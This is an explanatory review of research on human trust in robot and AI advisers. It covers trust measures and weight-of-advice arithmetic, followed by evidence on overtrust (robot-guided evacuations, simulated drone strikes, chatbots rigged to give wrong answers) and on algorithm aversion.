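# Trust in robot recommender systems: what makes people follow or distrust automated advice

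## Automated advice and how trust in it is measured

A robot recommender is a physical or pictured robot that suggests a choice to a person. It is one kind of automated adviser, which is any machine that gives recommendations, with or without a robot body. The experiment in *Do You Trust Me, Blindly?* (Herse, Vitale and colleagues, 2018) uses the scenario of a visitor asking a robot where to have dinner. At an airport, software marks a suitcase on an X-ray screen and an officer decides whether to open it. In a hospital, a program classes a shadow on a scan as a tumour and a radiographer decides whether to agree. The person makes the final decision in all three cases, though missing a cancer is far more serious than having a bad dinner.

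Chat programs have made automated advice common. More than 700 million people were using OpenAI's ChatGPT every week in 2025, according to figures that Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) cite in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, and most of their messages asked for information or practical guidance.

Research on trust in automation predates chat programs and grew out of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field worried that operators could make two opposite errors. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) called it misuse when people rely on automation and that reliance is not justified, and disuse when people reject what automation can do. They wrote that either error can compromise safety and profit.

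### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the adviser when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. This is close to Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help with one's goals in a situation where one could lose something. Reliance is acting on the advice. A traveller who eats at the restaurant a robot recommends has relied on it, even if she complains that it knows nothing about food. If she praises the robot but eats elsewhere, she has not relied on it.

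Some scholars doubt that "trust" is the right word for what these experiments measure. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) compare robotics research with sociology, where trust between people involves mutual commitment, submission to the other's judgement and the possibility of betrayal. A robot can disappoint people by breaking down or because they overrated it, but it cannot betray them. By this strict definition, most experiments on "trust in robots" study reliance on a tool. Wacquez and colleagues would still keep the word, and suggest a broader sense in which trust is a way of engaging with a situation without stopping to reason about it. The objection does not change the behavioural findings, which hold whether following wrong advice is called trust or reliance. It is a more serious problem for questionnaires with items based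 on human friendship and teamwork.

Two further terms compare a person's trust with the adviser's performance. Blind trust, or overtrust, means depending on an adviser more than its performance warrants, without checking it. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how often the adviser is right in the kind of case at hand. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023), who surveyed studies of trust calibration, describe it as a match between a system's perceived and actual trustworthiness. Blind trust therefore can't be identified by watching the person alone. An officer who opens every bag the software marks, and no others, may be complacent or may have learned that the software is excellent. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbot answers, repeats a warning from earlier reviews that observing people depend on a system is no substitute for evidence that it is trustworthy.

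### Asking people

The simplest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. A widely available one for robots is the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human–robot interaction), which K. E. Schaefer published in 2016. Its 40 items ask respondents what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, "function successfully", "have errors" or "tell the truth". The answers give a trust score between 0 and 100%. Some items suit any adviser, but others, such as whether the robot can keep classified information secure or tell friend from foe, make little sense for a robot that recommends restaurants.

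The scale has known weaknesses. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for robot research, gives it 31% on a checklist of good practice in the entry *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024). Schaefer's paper does not define trust or report a reliability statistic, and readers can identify only 11 of the 14 items in the short form it mentions. An alternative is Malle and Ullman's Multidimensional Measure of Trust, which has 16 items in its final form, according to the database's entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). The measure groups "predictable" and "consistent" under reliability and has separate items for capability. Many researchers want something quicker. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a project on robots that act on their own initiative, asks people to rate four statements, such as "I can trust the robot system", from 1 to 7 and averages the ratings.

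Trust scores from different studies are hard to compare because researchers measure trust in different ways. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles on trust in robots. Ten gave no definition of trust. Nine measured it with questions the researchers had written for their own study, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?", and only seven used a validated scale.

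### Watching people: decide, advise, decide again

Trust can also be measured by watching what people do with advice. In the standard experiment, the participant gives an answer, sees the advisor's recommendation, and then answers again, free to keep the first answer, adopt the advice or choose something in between. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge–advisor system, with the participant as the judge, and first used it to study advice between people.

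*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version with 89 participants and a machine adviser. Each trial showed a rectangle filled with blue and orange pixels. The participant estimated the proportion of the colours on a slider, saw the machine's estimate on a second slider, and then responded again. The screen then showed the true proportion, with shading to mark how far off each estimate had been, so that over many trials participants could learn how accurate they and the machine were.

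The first answer, given before the advice appears, lets the experimenter tell a person who followed the adviser from one who would have said the same thing anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them asked for an answer both before and after showing the advice. Four studies, some of them also among the 20, ran experiments that showed the advice from the start. This is closer to how a lot of software works, but it does not allow a before-and-after comparison.

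When the answer is a choice between options, researchers usually report two shares. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of decisions the person changed after seeing it. For numerical answers they calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

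In a hypothetical example, a traveller guesses that two cities are 400 kilometres apart, then changes her answer to 430 after seeing an adviser's estimate of 500. Her weight of advice is (430 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 30/100 = 0.3. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 400 and 1 if she had adopted 500. If the adviser's estimate had also been 400, the formula would divide by zero, and the trial could not be used to calculate weight of advice.

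Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 17,296 people and found an average weight of advice of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's. This is mostly a baseline for advice in general, since the method allows for human advisers as well as algorithms. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those who sounded good. A common benchmark is 50%, because the average of two independent, imperfect estimates tends to be more accurate than either. By that standard, people give their own opinion too much weight, but the benchmark assumes two roughly equal judges, and a much better adviser should get more than half the weight. Bailey and colleagues also could not rule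 out publication bias, which would mean the real average is lower.

If the traveller had reacted against the advice and moved to 390, her weight would be −0.1, but researchers usually record such values as 0, which pushes averages upward. Averages also hide how people decide. Someone who ignores the advice in 70% of trials and adopts it completely in the other 30% has a mean of 0.3 without ever having compromised. Love and colleagues had enough trials per person to look at individuals, and in their colour task, the most common pattern was to simply average the two estimates. That result may not apply to choosing a restaurant or an exit, because those options can't be averaged.

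### A worked example

Neither the weight of advice nor the switch fraction shows whether a person was right to change their answer. The following invented example uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

A person answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 70 right on her own. The adviser gets 80 right. Both are right on 60 questions, only she is right on 10, only the adviser is right on 20, and neither is right on 10. When both are wrong, they give the same answer because there are only two options, so they disagree only on the 30 questions that one of them gets right and the other gets wrong.

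If she never follows the adviser, she gets 60 + 10 = 70 answers right. If she always follows, she gets 60 + 20 = 80. If she could pick the correct side in every disagreement, she would get 60 + 10 + 20 = 90, more than either of them gets alone. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* makes the general point that advice, used well, can produce a better decision than any contributor would make alone, but that this requires an accurate view of both one's own competence and the adviser's.

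Suppose she switches to the adviser's answer in 18 of the 20 cases where only the adviser is right, and in 3 of the 10 cases where only she is right. She keeps her answer when the two agree.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Switches | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Only the adviser right | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
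| Total | 100 | 21 | 85 |

Her score of 85 is higher than the 70 she scored alone and the adviser's 80. She fell five points short of 90 because she made two kinds of mistake. The first is over-reliance, which means following wrong advice when one's own answer was right. She did this in 3 of the 10 cases where she was right and the adviser was wrong, a rate of 30%. The second is under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice when one's own answer was wrong. She did this in 2 of the 20 cases where only the adviser was right, a rate of 10%.

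Published rates are not always comparable, because studies count reliance differently. About half of the reviewed studies consider only cases where the person and the adviser disagreed at first. About half use an older convention, which Raees and Papangelis describe as looking only at the advice and the final answer. It counts every wrong recommendation that matches the final answer as over-reliance. Under this convention, her over-reliance rises from 30% to 65% with no change in her behaviour, because her final answer matches the adviser's in 13 of the 20 cases where the adviser is wrong, including 10 where she had the same wrong answer to begin with. Her under-reliance falls from 10% to 2.5%, because it is now 2 out of all 80 cases where the adviser is right.

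More trust would not help her. If the makers gave the adviser a friendlier voice and she then followed it every time, she would gain the 2 right answers she had been rejecting but lose the 7 she had got right by overruling it. Her score would drop from 85 to 80, yet a trust questionnaire would record an improvement. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge AI-written financial advice, therefore does not treat higher trust as desirable in itself.

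How often she switches is no guide either. She changed her answer 21 times in 30 disagreements, a rate of 70%. Another person might also switch in 70% of disagreements, but with no sense of which advice is good. That person would on average take 14 of the 20 good recommendations and 7 of the 10 bad ones, and finish with 60 + 14 + 3 = 77. Both have the same switch fraction and they end eight right answers apart. In general, a person who follows at one fixed rate *q* in every disagreement can expect 70 + 20*q* − 10*q* = 70 + 10*q* right answers, which cannot exceed 80 however large *q* becomes. To get past 80 one has to tell good advice from bad. (Signal detection measures, a set of statistics from the psychology of perception, separate this ability from a general readiness to say yes.)

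Calibrated trust is one way of getting there. If the questions were about photographs, and the adviser went wrong mostly on pictures taken at night, a person with calibrated trust would follow its advice on daylight pictures and rely on her own judgment for night ones. Without such a clue, her best policy in this example is to follow the adviser every time, since it is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. A person who trusts blindly therefore scores 80 here, compared with 70 for one who refuses all advice. But her score will fall if the adviser gets worse or meets a kind of case it handles badly. The example also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they are not in a hospital or an airport.

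### Why ratings and choices disagree

People's stated trust in automated advice sometimes matches their reliance on it closely enough that a questionnaire could almost replace an experiment. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) had 30 people play a missile-defence game in which software agents of varying quality helped them aim. Players could override the agent at any moment. The researchers could reliably estimate players' trust ratings from data on performance, task difficulty and reliance. The ratings probably matched behaviour closely because players could see every miss as it happened.

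In other settings, stated trust is only loosely related to following advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and following the AI's verdict, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. People who trusted the system less made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant said they had no option but to check because they distrusted the system.

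Jones and colleagues found a wider gap between what people did and how much trust they reported. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed reasoning questions with an assistant built on GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI language model, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. The researchers instructed one group's assistant to argue for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with the student again, and 61% of the group sided with it. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow such an assistant in a real situation, the same group gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7.

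For the last conversation, the experimenters had picked a question on which the student felt very unsure. They also estimated that about 40% of students across the experiment would have switched by chance, so the 61% is less surprising than it seems. The students' uncertainty helps to explain the gap between ratings and choices. People rate an adviser as a whole, but when they decide whether to switch, they compare its answer with their own on one question. A person can think poorly of an adviser and still think it more likely than she is to be right about something she knows nothing about. An expert, on the other hand, may rate the machine highly and rarely need it.

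Convenience is another reason people's reliance on a source can differ from their stated trust in it. In the interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because it invented facts and was weak at mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts but asked them fewer questions, because asking a person has social drawbacks that asking a machine does not. People also sometimes depend on a system they would not choose because they have no alternative. A questionnaire can also measure the wrong thing, as when its items cover how friendly or lifelike a robot is but the decision to follow it depends on whether it can find the way out.

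For most practical purposes, the choice matters more than the rating, because a patient's treatment depends on the radiographer's diagnosis, whatever the radiographer thinks of the software. Ratings can still help explain why people chose as they did.

### Three views of how people respond

Researchers disagree about whether people tend to trust automated advice too much or too little. Some argue that people are prone to automation bias, following a machine's suggestion despite contrary information or no longer looking for such information. Others argue that people reject advice from a computer even when they would accept it from a person or when it would improve their decision, which is known as algorithm aversion. A third group argues that people have no general leaning for or against machines, and follow an adviser to the extent that it seems competent at the task.

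## The view that people follow machines too readily

Alan Wagner, an engineer at Pennsylvania State University, has spent years testing whether people will follow robots out of buildings in simulated emergencies. In the abstract of a talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) wrote that people tend to overtrust robots, relying on them when they should not, which can put them in more danger. In *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) had suggested that people might do this because they assume a robot has knowledge. They named emergencies and self-driving cars as settings where overtrust could soon cause trouble.

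People who hold this view argue that warning signs that should make a person doubt bad advice often fail to do so when the advice comes from a machine. In their experiments, people followed a robot through smoke minutes after watching it get lost. Others changed their minds about whom to kill in a simulation because a robot disagreed, even though it had told them it could be wrong. People with a puzzle in front of them accepted a chatbot's wrong answer, and having the chatbot made them more confident.

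### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence comes from a staged fire. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, wanted to know whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing how well or badly it worked. They recruited volunteers, most of them college students, and told them to follow a robot to a conference room, where they would read an article and take a comprehension test. The researchers also said that they were testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

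Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot led participants to a conference room. The robot was brightly coloured, had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side and was controlled by a hidden researcher. For half of the participants in the main experiment, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the conference room. Once the participant was inside with the door closed, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the participant had originally come in through.

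All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just watched it get lost. Robinette said the team had expected them not to. The result is more surprising because people in evacuations sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know. These participants instead passed up the familiar way out to follow the robot's directions.

The team then tried other kinds of failure on further volunteers. With several, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. With others, the robot made its mistake during the emergency itself, by pointing to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way. Gizmodo reported that two people squeezed past the furniture, and Robinette and colleagues wrote that most people in this condition did not take the safe route back out the way they had come in.

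Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for further instructions and 3 left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed, so of the 16 in the extra conditions, 11 must have followed, 2 waited and 3 left. That is too few people, spread over several conditions, to show which kind of failure puts people off most. The researchers noticed that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, while errors from a few minutes earlier seemed to have little effect.

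The participants followed the robot, but it is less certain that they trusted it. The researchers guessed that it had become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. But the participants had also agreed to follow this robot, and knew that the team was testing it as a guide. When it started pointing again, some may have thought that the test was still going on and that a good volunteer would cooperate. Others may have doubted that a university would let them walk into a real fire, and so seen no reason to refuse.

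Wagner's later work also found less uniform compliance. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner ran an online version in which 480 people had 40 seconds to escape a simulated office. When the robot led the way and no one else was around, 75% followed it if it had guided them well earlier, and 60% if it had first taken them in a figure of eight. When a crowd of simulated people ran in the opposite direction, those shares fell to 45% and 12%. People were less willing to follow a robot that stood still and pointed them towards another robot further along than one that led the way; 27% did so with no crowd and no earlier mistake.

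A countdown on a screen is less frightening than smoke in a hallway, so these figures may understate what people would do in a real fire. Still, a quarter of the participants ignored a robot that had made no mistakes. The 2016 volunteers also had no other evacuees to watch, and people in the simulation gave a lot of weight to how a crowd moved.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Mosier and Skitka were writing about automation bias by 1996, and early work on it dealt mostly with aviation. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong suggestion without considering other information. For example, an airport officer might open a harmless bag because the software marked it, although her own screen plainly shows a hairdryer. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the software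 fails to mark a bag with a knife in it and the officer, who has stopped looking closely, waves it through.

Pilots have made both errors of commission, in which they follow wrong automated advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the automation fails to flag. In one study, all the pilots who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although in interviews they insisted that they would only reduce the engine to idle. In a 2001 study, pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions when they had an automated monitoring system than when they monitored the engines themselves. Two aviation studies found more errors of commission than of omission, while another found an omission rate of 55% and no errors of commission.

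Experiments with robots and chatbots mostly study errors of commission, since the adviser makes a suggestion and the researchers record whether people take it. The switch fraction and the weight of advice cannot measure errors of omission, because both require the machine to have given advice.

The cockpit findings do not show whether people trust machines in general or only machines that have worked well for them. Aircraft warnings are usually right, and pilots who rely on a dependable aid for years tend to check it less, which some researchers call learned carelessness. Experimenters have to use an unfamiliar machine to find out how people treat one with no track record.

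### Random advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a simulated drone mission. Each participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each for about two-thirds of a second. A tick on a photograph meant that enemies were inside, and a wavy line meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

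A robot then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as a machine programmed to process such images, but had also said that it could be wrong and that the decisions were the participant's. It could not actually process images. It agreed with the participant in half of the 12 rounds and disagreed in the rest, regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant answered a second time and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers did not reveal the correct answers during the task. They had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, to make them take the decisions seriously.

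In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their decision about the missile contradicted their first identification in 61.9%. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answer. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed.

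The second experiment tested 423 American adults online, using three on-screen machines that ranged from a talking humanoid to a device that showed its verdict in a text box. Participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the machine disagreed, and this rate differed little between the three machines. Their accuracy dropped from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing.

These percentages depend on how hard the task was, so they are not a general rate at which people obey machines. Holbrook and colleagues pilot-tested the images to make them hard enough that people would be unsure but not so hard that they would have no opinion. An easier task would have produced fewer reversals. Participants were also more likely to keep their first answer if it was right, so they did not follow the robot entirely blindly. Holbrook and colleagues add that their task does not resemble real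 military procedures and that future studies should test people with relevant expertise.

The task also asked people to remember a symbol, which a machine might do well. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, by contrast, participants who received a robot's advice often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none of them mentioned following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But these participants were describing their own reasoning, and the pilots who shut off their engines had also described themselves as more careful than they were.

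### Accepting wrong answers from chatbots

The strongest recent evidence for this view involves chatbots. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Because the errors were planted, the results don't show how often GPT-4o or a newer model would get such puzzles wrong.

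The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 worked without the chatbot. Those who had it used it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they used it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Access to it also raised confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

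The 79.8% figure covers only people who chose to open the chatbot and presumably wanted help. Across all questions where the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, people followed it about 42% of the time (52.8% × 79.8%). Shaw and Nave also did not ask people for an answer before the chatbot gave its own, so their data can't show how many of those who followed it would otherwise have been right. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. It is much smaller than 42 points because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway.

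Shaw and Nave call the pattern of adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own judgement, cognitive surrender. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, the deliberate use of a tool for part of a job, such as a calculator for a sum. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating chatbots as human, separates the two by whether the machine's output supports the user's judgement or replaces it. That distinction is clear in principle but hard to observe, because a person who reads the chatbot's explanation carefully and is wrongly convinced by it will produce the same data as a person who copies the answer without reading.

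AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Someone who accepts a wrong answer has no reason to look up the right one or ask somebody else, as they could have done after admitting they didn't know.

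### Why people follow

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people follow a machine that is wrong. Following it saves effort, and people may assume it has expertise. Following it may also relieve them of responsibility for the outcome. In an emergency, they may feel they have no time to think.

In the third of their chatbot experiments, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. Because the same participants received both pay and feedback, they may have tried harder for the money or learned from the feedback that the chatbot made mistakes.

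Saved effort explains the drone experiments much less well. Participants had already studied the images and given an answer before the robot spoke, so repeating that answer would have taken the least effort. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after the AI was gone, and the errors did not fade as they continued. Saved effort does not easily explain this either. The participants seem to have learned the AI's rule and believed it was correct.

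Assumed expertise fits these cases better. In the second drone experiment, participants rated the machine's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The more capable they thought it was compared with themselves, the more often they reversed their decisions when it disagreed. Similarly, in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with higher trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But both teams asked for these ratings after the task, so participants may have rated the machine more highly because they had just followed its advice. To show that assumed expertise causes people to follow advice, researchers would have to change what participants believe about the machine before they see its advice.

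There is less evidence on whether people follow machines to avoid responsibility. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they still felt responsible for a killing the robot had recommended. Aviation researchers have found that holding people accountable for their decisions reduces automation bias. This could be because they can no longer blame the machine, but accountable people also work harder, so the finding fits equally well with the explanation that people follow machines to save effort.

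The Georgia Tech team suggested urgency as an explanation for over-reliance, but later tests have given it little support. Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. They did worse on the puzzles, but they did not consult the chatbot more often, and they followed its wrong answers at about the same rate as people with unlimited time (72.3% and 74.6%). Participants in the drone experiments could take as long as they liked and still gave way in most disagreements. Over-reliance therefore does not require urgency. Fear might still add to it, and a time limit on a puzzle is a poor test of that because it is unlikely to frighten people as much as an alarm and a smoke-filled hallway.

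### When following is reasonable

The main objection to this view is that people who know nothing better can sensibly follow an unknown adviser. Gizmodo made this point about the evacuation experiment, suggesting that people may have assumed someone had programmed the robot to send them to the best exit, for example to keep them away from a fire near the door they had used. A building's emergency robot might well have information that a visitor lacks.

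The drone experiments allow a more exact version of the objection. Suppose that a person is right with probability *p*, the adviser is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. As in the 100-question example, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The chance that it is the adviser is

*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)]

When a person and a machine disagree, the machine is more likely to be right if its accuracy, *a*, is greater than the person's, *p*. The students were right about 72% of the time. If they assumed that a machine built for the job would be right 80% of the time, they should have expected it to be right in 0.224 / (0.224 + 0.144), or 61%, of their disagreements, so switching was the better bet. The machine was actually guessing, so the true figure was 28%.

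Holbrook and colleagues reply that people could have inferred that the robot was faulty, because it admitted to being fallible and then disagreed with them half of the time. But that would have been hard to infer. A robot that really was right 80% of the time would disagree with such a student in about 37% of rounds, or between four and five times in 12. By chance alone, it would disagree six or more times in about a quarter of sessions. Because the students weren't told the correct answers, they could hardly tell a good robot from a random one.

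Even the chatbot experiments partly support the objection. The table compares the share of questions people got right with and without the chatbot, counting right and wrong advice together.

| Shaw and Nave's participants | Without chatbot | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 38.9% |
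| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

In four of the five groups, people did somewhat better with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time than alone. The comparison is rough, because in the second and third experiments each person answered only one question without the chatbot. Still, the result makes sense, since people who solve fewer than half of the puzzles alone can gain from an adviser that gets half of them right. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy.

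The objection works best where people had nothing better to go on than the machine's advice, but in several of these experiments they had something better. The evacuees knew a marked way out, and half of them had just seen the robot get lost. Those it directed into a dark room could see that there was no exit. The people in the last row of the table could solve nearly two-thirds of the puzzles on their own once they had a reason to try, and at that level the chatbot no longer helped them.

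Confidence can also help distinguish a sensible gamble from blind trust. A person who follows an adviser only because she has nothing better should remain unsure. Students in the first drone experiment who switched to the robot's answer did remain unsure. They were about 48% confident afterwards, almost the same as before. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they had the chatbot, and in the third experiment they were as confident when it was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right. Those given pay and feedback learned after every question whether they had answered correctly, but they still accepted the chatbot's wrong answers more than half of the time.

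## The view that people reject machine advice too readily

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared people's predictions with those of statistical formulas, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. Many professionals nevertheless continued to forecast without algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reluctance and proposed that it arises because people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person when both make the same mistake.

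"Algorithm Aversion" gives the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She will probably shrug it off, but if her satnav had suggested the detour, she might hesitate to use it again. The paper uses "algorithm" to mean any forecasting rule based on evidence, and the machines in its experiments were statistical models that had no body or voice and could not converse.

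### Watching a model make mistakes

In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read eight facts about a real former applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how the applicant had ranked among classmates on a combined measure of grades, reputation and career success. The researchers told them that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same facts.

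One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Another group saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third group did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for the next ten applicants, and they could not mix the two. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the actual result earned a dollar.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, in which people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. They found it again among 354 people who chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. In a further experiment, 206 people saw both sets of forecasts, and they were still reluctant to use the model under three payment rules.

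People's errors were larger than the model's in every experiment, by 15–29% when they predicted students' success and by 90–97% when they ranked states. Of the 741 participants who saw both perform, 610 saw the model do better. Even these 610 were less likely to bet on the model than participants who had not seen it perform, although in the smaller airline experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

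Participants who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had no practice and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after it, a drop too small to rule out chance.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people's initial expectations were much too high. In the larger airline experiment, people without practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only 6. Experience with the model lowered this expectation to about 15. It also lowered the number of states people expected to rank exactly right themselves from about 17 to 8, though the true figure was 2.

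But participants only needed to know which forecaster was better to choose well. Those who had seen both still expected the model to get nearly twice as many states exactly right as they would themselves. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose to bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. This may be partly because people are attached to their own judgement, since they seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

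### Giving people a say

An all-or-nothing choice is a harsh test of whether people will use a machine. The same three researchers tried a gentler test in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (*Management Science*, 2018). The figures here come from an early manuscript with four experiments; a later version (2016) has three.

In the first experiment, 288 people predicted high-school students' scores on a mathematics test and were told that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. In the second experiment, with 1,040 people and the airline task, the share rose from 47% to 75% or 77%, depending on the kind of change allowed.

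Part of that rise can be explained without psychology, because people who can adjust a forecast get to see it and can use information the model lacks, which makes an adjustable model more useful to them. The third experiment, with 816 people, tested how much this explains by reducing the permitted adjustment. The share of people who chose the model was 71% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2, compared with 47% when they could not adjust them at all. A change of 2 percentiles can hardly improve forecasts that are off by 17.5. People seem to have wanted some control over the result and to have cared little how much they had.

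People also adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those who could move them by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 5 on average, and those who could move them by up to 2 moved them by 1.3.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned 818 people to a method for making ten forecasts, told them how they had done, and let them choose a method for ten more. People who had used the model unaltered became less satisfied and less confident once they learned its errors, but those who had been able to adjust it did not. Being able to adjust the model also made people more willing to rely on it entirely in the second round, when 30% of them chose to do so, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it unaltered.

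### Showing people how the model works

If people refuse a model because they can't see how it reaches its answers, showing them should help as much as letting them adjust it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two remedies in a study of 280 online participants, who predicted how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. The model was a generalised additive model, which works out a separate effect for each factor, such as temperature or time of day, and adds the effects together. Half the participants saw these effects drawn as curves before deciding whether to use the model.

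People were again more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its predictions. When they could shift the predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not change them. Seeing the curves made little difference. Of those who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

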